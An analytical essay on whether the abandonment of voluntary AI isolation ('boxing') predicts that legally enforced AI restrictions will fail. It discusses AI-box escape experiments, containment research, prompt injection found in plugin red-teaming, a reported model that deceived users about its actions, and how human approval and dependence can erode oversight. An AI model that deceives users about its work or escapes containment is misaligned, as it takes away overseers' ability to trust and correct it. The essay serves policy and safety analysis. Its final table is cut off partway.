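# Whether the failure of voluntary AI isolation predicts the fate of legally enforced AI restrictions

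## What was AI isolation, and how does a legal restriction differ from it?

AI isolation, called boxing in older writing, means cutting an AI system off from the internet, from tools and from most people, so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI debated the idea from the early 2000s, long before any system was capable enough to need it. When capable systems arrived, their developers connected them to search engines, then to other companies' software, and by 2026 to users' email and passwords. Some people argue that isolation failed because a connected AI is more useful, and that any other restriction will fail for the same reason, including one passed by a parliament. Others think this argument confuses a precaution that a company can drop whenever it likes with a rule enforced by investigators and fines.

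### What isolating an AI would have meant

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, gave a standard version of AI isolation as the opening line of an imaginary argument: keep the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. In practice, this means a computer with no network connection, a text terminal, and a short list of people allowed to use it. The appeal is that the programmers don't have to understand the AI's motives first, because whatever those motives are, the AI can act on the world only through a channel that a person is watching.

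A more modest version uses the box only for testing. Developers have to test a system to find out whether it is dangerous, but a capable enough system might tamper with the test or copy itself onto the internet. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) therefore asked in *The AGI Containment Problem* how to build a container for safe testing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Such a box is temporary, and the idea allows developers to connect the system once the tests are over.

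Yudkowsky expected that an AI much cleverer than its keepers would talk one of them into opening the box. He tested this informally in March and July 2002, playing the AI in private chats of at least two hours with people who played the gatekeeper. Babcock and colleagues recount that he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out, and that others later did the same. He called the results anecdotal, which seems right, and kept the conversations secret.

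The other old objection is that isolating an AI sacrifices its usefulness, and it bears more directly on what happened later. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, gives the extreme case of an AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete, with nobody allowed near them. That AI is perfectly safe but perfectly useless. To get a new technology out of it, somebody has to open a channel, and any channel that can carry the technology can also carry something harmful.

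Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by what they cost the developer. A "light" measure costs about as much as adopting a software library, a "medium" one involves noticeable compromises in performance or ease of development, and a "heavy" one severely hinders the work or the usefulness of the result. Letting the AI answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, for instance, but that is a heavy measure. They thought the existing proposals too burdensome for competitive projects, and for the research of 2016 they expected developers to adopt nothing beyond the light ones. So specialists in containment doubted that developers would pay for the full box well before there was a chatbot to put in it. (Whether any developer ever did adopt isolation, and so had something to abandon, is a separate question.)

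### How developers connected their systems

Facebook released BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that could query a search engine, in July 2021. OpenAI followed that December with WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only browser. OpenAI said it wanted to improve accuracy, because GPT-3 tended to make things up when a question required obscure facts. The commands that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues list in *WebGPT* limited the model to searching Bing, following links, moving around a page, quoting from it and stopping. Even with this limited access, human judges preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had demonstrated the browser for it, and 69% of the time over the top-voted answers on Reddit.

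The same paper briefly discusses the risks of live web access. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce the trick once the model found it by chance. They judged the danger from WebGPT itself to be very low, because its commands did not allow this and it was far from capable enough to get round them. For much more capable models they proposed something close to a norm, under which the stronger the model, the heavier the burden of proving that web access is safe, even during training. (WebGPT did have live access during training, so Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that developers don't give AIs the internet at that stage is not true of every model.) The norm was sensible, but nobody outside OpenAI could hold the company to it.

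The first mass-market product came fourteen months later. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a limited preview of a new version of Bing with a chat function that drew on live search results, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The new Bing ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT. In its announcement, Microsoft listed safeguards against misinformation and harmful content but did not address the question Nakano and colleagues had raised, whether giving a more powerful model web access requires a stronger justification.

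OpenAI then introduced plugins on 23 March 2023, which let ChatGPT use outside services. The first set came from twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) says that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch because they made so many new uses possible. It also reports that testers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get past safety restrictions and carry out "prompt injection", in which outside text overrides the model's instructions.

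OpenAI kept the model partly isolated. Its own browsing plugin could make only GET requests, which fetch web pages, so it could not submit forms or buy anything. A second plugin let the model write and run code, but only in a walled-off environment with no internet connection. OpenAI admitted that this made the code plugin less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff", which it later changed.

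Yudkowsky's rules for his 2002 experiment mention a connection limited to GET requests as an example of something a real AI could obviously use to escape. In 2023, OpenAI used the same limit as a safety feature for a chatbot. The two judgements don't strictly conflict, because Yudkowsky was picturing an AI far beyond human ability, and OpenAI itself said the limit reduced the risks without eliminating them.

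Over the next two years, developers moved from models that read the web to models that act on it. In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of answering one question.

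By late 2026 the agents had become consumer products. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working while the user is away. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each one has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that the agents can now sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager, and that American Plus subscribers can complete purchases inside ChatGPT, also with approval. In 2023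 OpenAI had deliberately kept its browser away from forms and transactions. Less than four years later its agents handle both, and the main safeguard left for those actions is the user's approval.

Like OpenAI, Meta had been promoting its own agent, a consumer product called Muse. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which an isolated agent could not make. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how the journalist Casey Newton's agent used such access to turn down a radio invitation that clashed with his calendar, draft an email to a lawyer, and find his lease in order to fill in an insurance form.

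According to the same report, however, OpenAI also gave up a valuable product partly on safety grounds. The day before the launch, which widened its agents' access to people's accounts, the company announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Concern for its reputation or the prospect of angry customers may explain this decision as well as conscience does. Whatever the motive, developers do sometimes give up something useful when no law requires it.

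### Four kinds of restraint

Restrictions range from OpenAI's GET-only browser to an act of parliament, and it helps to rank them by who can remove them.

| Restraint | Who can drop it | What dropping it costs | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's practice | The firm, at any time | No penalty; perhaps some reputation, often outweighed by a better product | Outsiders, if the change shows in the product; for practices inside the lab, perhaps only staff |
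| A joint promise by several firms | Any signatory, for itself | Bad press and irritated co-signatories; no legal penalty | Journalists, researchers and the other signatories, where the promised conduct is public |
| A law requiring disclosure | Lawmakers or a court; a firm can only disobey | Investigation and fines for hiding or misreporting; often nothing for openly weakening the safeguard itself | The authority and any reader, if a document is missing; a false one is harder to catch |
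| A law forbidding or delaying something valuable | Lawmakers or a court; a firm can only disobey | Fines, and possibly an order to withdraw the product | The authority, customers, and rivals who obeyed and lost business by it |

The norm in the WebGPT paper belongs on the bottom rung, and the safety commitments that seven American companies gave the White House in July 2023 belong on the second. Most of the evidence about the two upper rungs comes from two laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the companies that train the most capable models to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans certain uses of AI and puts duties on the providers of other AI, including "general-purpose AI models" (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots). SB 53 therefore belongs mostly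 on the third rung, while the AI Act has provisions on both upper rungs.

"Dropping" a restriction means something different on the third rung than on the second. A firm ends its own practice when it stops following it, but a firm that stops following a law has broken it, and the law still applies to that firm and its competitors. Removing the law requires persuading a legislature or a court, which is slower and more public than changing a product setting. Laws do get amended, delayed and left unenforced, though, and a legal duty that no authority checks is in practice little stronger than a promise.

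The ladder also mixes legal force with cost, and the two are worth keeping separate. Going from the first rung to the third adds legal force. Going from the third to the fourth adds cost, since a firm can publish a document and still sell everything it planned to sell, whereas a ban or a delay takes away revenue. Isolation was unusual because it never had more legal force than the first rung but would have cost developers as much as anything on the fourth. It would have ruled out nearly every product described above.

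That makes isolation hard to compare with actual laws. SB 53 requires firms to give up little, so their compliance would be little evidence of whether legal force can withstand the incentive to make AI useful. A closer comparison would be a binding rule that makes developers give up about as much as isolation would have, but such rules are rarer.

### The inference, step by step

The usefulness argument is the pessimistic view that any restriction making AI less useful will be abandoned, whatever its legal form. People usually state it in a sentence or two and cite the history of AI isolation as evidence, but the full argument needs at least four premises.

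1. Isolation was a real option for AI developers, and they gave it up.
2. They gave it up because connected systems are more useful, and therefore more profitable, than isolated ones.
3. Other restrictions that matter for safety also make AI less useful, so developers are under the same pressure to get rid of them.
4. Legal force does not change how that pressure ends. Developers who would have dropped a voluntary precaution will break the corresponding law, move out of its reach, or get it weakened or repealed.

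*Conclusion:* legally enforced restrictions on AI will go the way of isolation.

The chronology supports the second premise fairly well, at least for OpenAI, which said explicitly that access made its models more useful and that users were asking for it. It supports the first premise less well, because it shows developers opening access in steps and lifting limits they had set themselves, not abandoning complete isolation. The third premise is plausible for bans and delays but rather weak for disclosure, which reduces usefulness only a little.

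The chronology is not evidence for or against the fourth premise, because no law required any of the limits that developers lifted. The premise needs other evidence, and the argument needs a strong version of it. If legal force merely slows the pressure, or prevents evasions that take few resources but not those that take many, the argument supports only a much less surprising conclusion, something like "burdensome AI laws will be hard to keep".

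One can also accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will give AI systems all the access that is profitable, "absent a radical change of course". The change they argue for in their book is an international treaty against building superintelligence, which is a rule on the top rung.

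## Why do some people expect usefulness to defeat every restriction?

Yudkowsky and Soares can ask for a treaty without contradicting themselves, because *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* makes two separate claims about isolation. It predicts that companies will open whatever channels are profitable, since a developer that held back would lose out to a more reckless one. It also claims that a box with a useful AI in it isn't safe, which would hold even for a developer with no interest in money.

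Their example is Alice, the only person the AI may talk to. Her job is to get some miraculous new technology out of it, which nearly guarantees that she will carry out steps she doesn't understand. The AI can then act in the world through her. This would happen even if nobody could manipulate Alice, because her job requires instructions beyond her understanding, though readers often take the example as a story about a clever AI manipulating its gatekeeper. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a more gradual version, in which a system that can only talk comes to act through its user as the user stops second-guessing it. A developer may check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm depends on how much the user trusts the answer, and that changes with use.

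Only the prediction about companies concerns incentives, so only that prediction could carry over from voluntary precautions to laws. Alice faces the same problem whether a company chose to isolate the AI or a law required it. That problem is a reason to think a law requiring isolation would protect people less than its drafters hoped, but it has no bearing on whether companies would obey that law or a law against training the most dangerous systems.

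Yudkowsky and Soares don't extend the prediction to legally enforced restrictions. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the same online supplement, they say that their treaty would need monitoring and strict enforcement, and cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as some precedent for checking compliance. They have also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, while admitting that they are not well versed in international law. Their decision to draft a treaty suggests they don't believe that profit defeats every rule, though governments may never sign it.

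### Why AIs that act tend to beat AIs that advise

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest account of the commercial pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to a 2011 proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Such a system is a "tool AI", and one that carries out its own choices is an "agent AI". A tool AI needn't be fully isolated (Google Maps has an enormous number of users), but its answers take effect only when a person acts on them, which is much of what the box was meant to ensure.

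Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, and an AI does the rest s times as fast. The whole job then runs 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast, which can't exceed 1/h however large s becomes. In Gwern's example, a person causes half of the delay in an automated trading decision, so h is 0.5 and the trading can run at most twice as fast, a crippling limit for a high-frequency trader whose rivals have removed the person.

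The same arithmetic shows why the pressure grows as AI improves. Suppose a ten-minute job includes one minute of human review. At first, skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. Once the AI can do the other nine minutes of work in one second, the review takes up 60 of the job's 61 seconds, and skipping it makes the job 61 times faster.

People working with a program can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Gwern also describes the US Air Force struggling to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, with signs that operational pressure was turning those pilots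 into rubber stamps.

The essay's other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent is never worse than the best tool. (Gwern admits this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.) This still allows a tie, but learning also involves many choices, such as which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, which examples to study and which experiments to run. A system that makes these choices well can learn more with less data and computation.

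In a toy problem that illustrates how large the effect can be, a learner tries to find the dose above which a drug becomes toxic. If it studies doses picked at random, the number of examples it needs to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. If it picks each dose itself, it can halve the remaining range every time, so the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, it would need roughly a thousand examples with random doses and about ten with doses it chooses.

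I<br>

Much of this has little to do with isolation, though. One of Gwern's cases is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. That self-play required no access to the outside world. A developer could likewise let a model choose its own examples and how long to think while keeping it isolated, although the model would miss whatever it could have learned from web searches and real experiments. The economic argument is therefore the main explanation for why developers give up isolation.

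Gwern has a good record on that point. Most of the essay predates ChatGPT, and not everyone agreed with it. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts that by 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google were all promoting agents, which users wanted and investors found exciting. Gwern is more cautious about law, accepting that legal regulation and fear of disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs" and insisting only that the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

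### Three ways to defeat a law

Pressure can defeat a legal restriction only if somebody acts on it. Companies can break the law, in secret or by treating the fines as a cost of business. They can avoid it by moving the work or the product's release to another country. Voters and legislators can repeal it, weaken it, or decline to pass it in the first place.

These routes share a motive, but each requires something more. Breaking a law makes commercial sense only if the gain outweighs the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Leaving requires somewhere else to operate, and a law that doesn't restrict sales from abroad. Repeal requires persuading people who may not share in the profits, although they may well like the product. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI research by regulation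 to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology, which creates jobs and cures diseases. His prediction is about what legislators will do, so it could be right even if every company obeyed every law.

The history of isolation displays none of these routes, since there was no law to break, leave or repeal.

Older laws are better evidence, and some of it favours the pessimists. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, give several examples in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay that ends with a job advertisement. In the early nineteenth century Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers got the designs out. Britain also forbade skilled workers to emigrate, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an earlier paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, concludes that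 the country failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government backdoor, but encryption software spread around the world over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years. The British case is mostly one of law-breaking, while in the American case the technology seems to have moved beyond the law's reach before the government gave up.

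So usefulness can defeat binding law. But the British ban was unusually fragile. It was meant to keep other countries from having machines that British factories used freely, and once a single design leaked abroad, punishing the smuggler couldn't undo the damage. By contrast, if one bank breaks a rule about how banks may use AI to assess loans, the others are still bound by it.

Some AI rules do resemble the British ban. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and is not the Barnett of Mechanize.) He points out that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and he thinks releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. A law meant to keep such a model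 out of circulation may therefore fail permanently the first time somebody breaks it.

A law can also lose its effect while everybody obeys it. A legislature might require a person to approve each of an AI's decisions. If the workload affects those people the way Gwern saw it affect drone pilots, they will keep approving decisions without checking them. This is closer to Alice's problem than to disobedience, and larger fines for disobedience wouldn't fix it.

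### Why restriction may get harder with time

Several writers expect AI to become more useful the more people use it, because people rearrange their work around it and lose the ability to do without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this as a cycle. Companies begin by handing over email and administration. As AI speeds up business, they need more AI to keep up, and they hand over more important decisions. Eventually AI becomes like the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption.

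Peter Barnett adds that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and that people may come to value AI as a companion or for its contributions to medicine. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse, but thinks the political influence of AI companies is reversible. If he is right, dependence would affect the law mainly through the repeal of restrictions, since voters would have more to lose from them each year.

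Dependence could weaken enforcement too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep full legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A regulator might be entitled to switch off the system that runs a country's payments but never dare to. The paper also suggests keeping independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and tested transition procedures.

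All of this is a forecast, and none of these works measures how fast dependence is growing. The mechanism seems plausible, but it protects existing AI more than future models, because people depend on what they already use. Peter Barnett's preferred restrictions would limit the training of new models but let existing ones keep running, because people would then lose less. Somebody whose agent handles their refunds and insurance forms would notice at once if a government banned it, but might not notice a year's delay to its successor, though investors would. Barnett also allows that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI, in which case wider use would make restriction more popular.

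### Useful things that people have held back

Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks it is easy to find valuable technologies that people have held back for a long time. Such examples should be hard to find if usefulness defeated every restriction. Her list of technologies slowed by concern about safety or ethics includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

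Grace's list is rough because she guesses at the economic value of these technologies and mixes statutes with professional norms and plain distaste. She also mentions penicillin, which nobody was trying to suppress. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. If an opportunity that large can go unused for eleven years, economic forces are weaker than people tend to assume.

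AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* later examined three cases more closely. It reports that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion a year, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even the research. Safety oversight has made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Ethical rules held up trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with covid and might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Norms were particularly strong when backed by enforceable regulation. A drug company that ignored both would have risked a fine, its standing in medicine, and perhaps its existence.

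The nuclear case also shows the opposite of growing dependence, because an early restriction made the technology less useful and so became easier to keep. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them, but from about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the plants stayed uncompetitive in many places.

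The main weakness of AI Impacts' cases, which it acknowledges, is that it is unclear who could have profited. The benefits of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine go largely to the public, so any one company or agency may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The value of AI looks easier to capture, and Microsoft had recently put $10 billion into OpenAI hoping to capture some of it.

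Barnett and colleagues have what I think is<br>

a stronger answer to lists like Grace's. Giving up nuclear power is easy, they argue, when coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. Cloning would take many decades to give a country any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. The real test is a technology with no substitute and a quick payoff, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. When the advantages are "quick, overwhelming", they conclude, attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail.

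Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any technology that people held back that its advantage wasn't decisive after all. He adds that energy is a poor example for determinists. Governments subsidised renewable power for years before it could compete, and so created a substitute for fossil fuels that the market had not supplied. (Drago has a commercial stake too, as co-founder of a startup, Workshop Labs.)

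Drago is right about the risk of circular reasoning, but the test of substitutes is better than he allows, because one can apply it in advance. AI as a whole has no close substitute and brings benefits quickly, so Grace's list is weak evidence that governments could make the world give it up. Most laws only forbid a particular use or require a test before release, so the substitute is the same AI, used lawfully. On the Mechanize founders' own reasoning, a rule requiring an agent to ask before spending its user's money should be fairly easy to keep, because an agent that asks is a close substitute for one that doesn't. A rule requiring isolation should be very hard to keep, because a chatbot sealed off from the internet is a poor substitute for one that can search it.

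They partly concede this, since they accept that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also accepts that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

Usefulness makes a restriction harder to maintain, but not always impossible. Companies give up more revenue, regulators need more money and staff to catch the ones that cheat, and legislators risk more votes. Grace complains that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure, however small, as unlimited, when outcomes often depend on "actual finite quantities". Governments sometimes accept heavy burdens for a very long time, as the United States has to restrict nuclear power, though it stopped doing so for encryption within five years.

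## How much does the abandonment of isolation prove if no one had adopted it?

The usefulness argument assumes that developers had isolation as a real option and gave it up. "Gave it up" could mean that they isolated their systems and later stopped, that they publicly promised to isolate them and didn't, or, more loosely, that other people predicted isolation but the developers never planned it. The difference matters because the argument is about whether restrictions last. Dropping an existing practice is evidence about that, but a failed prediction is mainly evidence about which restrictions companies take on in the first place.

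### Who asked for isolation, and who promised it

Isolation did have advocates. In 2002 Yudkowsky would play his AI-box game only against people who wanted to contain a superhuman AI in a box, so he evidently thought there were some. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues wrote that a proper test container would have to block unintended channels (including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk), stop the AI from altering its own logs, shut it down if it went outside its limits, and restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. Unplugging the computer from the internet achieves only a little of this, and they knew of no software that did all of it. A follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), still aimed to help researchers develop such software. Companies could not have abandoned the full container, because it was still a research project and none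 of them had it.

A company could still have taken the lesser step of keeping its models offline. Sam Altman suggested a similar measure, but as a law, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which he wrote in 2015 before he co-founded OpenAI. He said governments could require development beyond "a certain checkpoint" to happen only on airgapped computers, which have no network connection. He didn't define the checkpoint, and he doubted that the rule would stop anything except accidents, because humans would always be the weak link. But he expected most large companies and venture-backed startups, a group that would include companies like OpenAI, to comply, since they generally don't want to break major laws.

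Much of the theoretical work argued against relying on isolation. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, one of Babcock's co-authors, quotes a description of the general consensus among researchers that nobody could maintain confinement successfully. He also cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is "incomputable". The proof concerns a procedure that could examine any program and decide whether running it would harm people. No such procedure can exist, for much the same reason that no general method can tell whether every program eventually stops. A program might do harm only after finishing some other calculation, so the procedure would have to determine whether that calculation finishes. As Yampolskiy notes, the result covers arbitrary programs. A developer deciding whether to connect one particular model to the internet doesn't need a procedure that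 works for every program.

Others worried more that developers would release an AI than that it would escape. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) pointed out that an AI's creators might free it voluntarily, for economic benefit or under competitive pressure, and might even put it in charge of a major corporation.

No frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) seems ever to have promised isolation. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI came nearest when they proposed a rising burden of proof for web access, but they offered it only as an opinion and set no threshold. Even people who followed the companies closely disagreed about their plans. In one forum discussion after WebGPT, a participant worried that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were relying on boxing (isolating a model from the outside world).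 Another replied that he had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind.

Isolation was therefore mostly something people wrongly predicted developers would do. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky and Soares recall sceptics who, some fifteen years earlier, had insisted that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action. Developers proved them wrong but broke no promise in doing so. OpenAI did abandon a small practice of this kind when it loosened the limits it had put on its 2023 plugins, but those limits applied to particular tools attached to a model that millions of people were already using.

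If developers never adopted isolation, its history gives the usefulness argument little evidence about how long a restriction lasts once it exists, and a law has to exist before anyone can break or repeal it. A pessimist could reply that a precaution too burdensome for anyone to adopt is even better evidence of how strong the pressure is. That's fair, but it bears mostly on whether legislatures will pass burdensome laws, and much less on whether companies will obey them.

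### The dispute over GPT-4's plugins

In early 2023, people began arguing about who was to blame. A week after Microsoft launched the new Bing, the AI researcher Beren (2023) wrote in *Boxing might work but we wont use it* that "clearly that ship has sailed". OpenAI followed with plugins in March. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called direct access to the internet and other companies' software "the least safe possible option", though he could see why OpenAI wanted it. He wondered how long the limit on OpenAI's browser would last. One reader complained that OpenAI was ignoring safety in a way that would force its competitors to do the same.

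The physicist Max Tegmark made the accusation most directly in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He wrote that, according to conventional wisdom, developers were not supposed to teach powerful AI to code, connect it to the internet, give it a public API (an interface that lets other people's programs use it), or start an arms race. He argued that the industry had broken all of these rules and so had proven itself incapable of self-regulation.

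"Violated" suggests that the companies had accepted these rules, and Tegmark gives no example of one that did. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thought that even the safety community hadn't asked for them. In the commenter's satirical history, Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill everyone, and technological optimists suggest putting it in a box. Yudkowsky convinces them that a box won't work, so they don't bother, and the safety community is then shocked. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's argument was correct, but found it strange to complain about something not happening when "no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

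One commenter in the thread had proposed training a general AI on data with no information about humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox (a walled-off computing environment), and selling harmless products such as art and games. By this person's account, worried safety researchers first replied that the plan might gain a little time but wouldn't contain a vastly superhuman AI. Some months later, they decided it looked reasonable compared with what the companies were doing. Another commenter called the neglect of boxing (isolating an AI) the community's largest failure so far, but conceded that OpenAI and its rivals would probably have resisted it.

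"No one" is an exaggeration, given Altman's post and the work on containers, but those proposals were addressed to researchers or governments. There seems to have been no organised campaign to make companies keep their models offline, so companies never had to refuse one.

The commenter who wrote the satire thought that nobody could know whether a campaign for isolation would have worked. Tegmark noted in his article that neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had agreed to a recent, well-publicised call for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. "No player can pause alone," he wrote. This is weak evidence, because a pause is a different request from isolation, but it suggests that a more public campaign would not have been enough.

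Mowshowitz also noticed, awkwardly for his own side of the dispute, that developers could already use the API to connect GPT-4 to almost anything, so the plugins did little that a competent programmer couldn't. He still thought they mattered, because they made connection easy for ordinary users, rewarded people for building more connections, encouraged bad habits, and came with a model that OpenAI had specially trained to use them. But outside programmers had been connecting GPT-4 to their own software from the start, so it is hard to say that the plugins opened a sealed system in March 2023.

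### Isolation as a way to buy time

Many arguments against boxing are about an AI far smarter than its keepers. Yudkowsky's imaginary objector of 2002 concedes that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than a human. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the forum where much of this debate took place, also allows that attempts to box an AI "may add some degree of safety".

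Beren had been more hopeful than most about isolating an AI in a box. He thought developers could use a box to prevent an AI from rapidly improving itself, and to test ways of aligning it (giving it the goals its developers intend) in simulation. He also thought the developers would know far more about the AI than it knew about them, and that even a superintelligent AI wouldn't be omniscient, so it would struggle to anticipate several independent defences whose details were kept secret. He later gave up on the idea because he stopped believing that people would use a box well, or even try to. He gave no technical reason.

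An imperfect box may still be worth having if the time it gains goes into alignment research, despite the objections that it creates false confidence and that a capable enough AI will eventually get out. This seems right for systems near human ability, as long as developers treat the box as a delay and don't take the AI's good behaviour inside as proof that it is safe outside.

Temporary isolation also makes the later history harder to interpret. A developer that tested each model in isolation and then released it to the internet would have followed the advice of Babcock and colleagues, but its finished products would look just like those of a developer that never isolated anything. Internet-connected products alone therefore can't show that this kind of isolation failed. Web access during training, which WebGPT had, is better evidence.

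### The isolation that remains

The forum post *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered?* defines a box as a collection of failsafes that confine a system. A "trivial box" has no failsafes, for example when an AI has unrestricted access to the internet. By this definition, isolation comes in degrees, and developers have kept some of it.

Developers still run AI-written code in closed environments, for example, and use similar environments to test models for dangerous abilities before release. These environments mostly rely on ordinary security tools, such as virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer inside a real one. Such tools can fail, and several incidents in 2026 involved test environments. Developers also sometimes release a model only to selected customers at first. This keeps most people from using the model but doesn't necessarily keep it off the internet,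 since those customers may connect it to many other systems.

Cutting one of a model's tools off from the internet achieves little if another tool is still connected. The day after OpenAI announced its plugins, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out that the company had cut its code environment off from the internet for safety while partnering with Zapier, whose plugin would let the same model carry out over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. A model that couldn't send an email by running code could still send one through Zapier.

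The precautions that remain are roughly the "light" containment that Babcock and colleagues predicted. A sandbox for testing doesn't limit the finished product, and a restricted release delays revenue without giving it up. Usefulness does seem to be a good guide to which voluntary precautions survive, but people can accept that and still think laws are different.

### How far the evidence should move anybody

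Hypothesis A is that every restriction on AI will fall, whatever its legal form. Hypothesis B is that only restraints a firm can drop on its own will fall. Suppose, purely for illustration since nobody has measured these probabilities, that the observed abandonment of isolation has a probability of 0.95 under A and 0.90 under B. Under Bayes' rule, a person's prior odds are multiplied by the ratio of these two numbers, so someone who began with even odds would now have odds of 0.95 to 0.90, or about 51 to 49, in favour of A.

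The odds barely change because no law required isolation, so developers were likely to do without it under both hypotheses. A pessimist might assign this outcome a lower probability under B, say 0.5, which would move the odds to about 66 to 34. But under B, firms drop restraints they can drop alone, so the probability that they would drop a very expensive one must be higher than 0.5.

The evidence does count heavily against a more optimistic view, Hypothesis C, which is that firms accept large costs for safety unprompted. If C were true, the probability that isolation would be abandoned would be only 0.2. Someone who began by thinking all three hypotheses equally likely would revise those probabilities as follows.

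| Hypothesis | Probability it gives to the abandonment | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every restriction falls | 0.95 | 33% | 46% |
| B: only restraints that a firm can drop alone fall | 0.90 | 33% | 44% |
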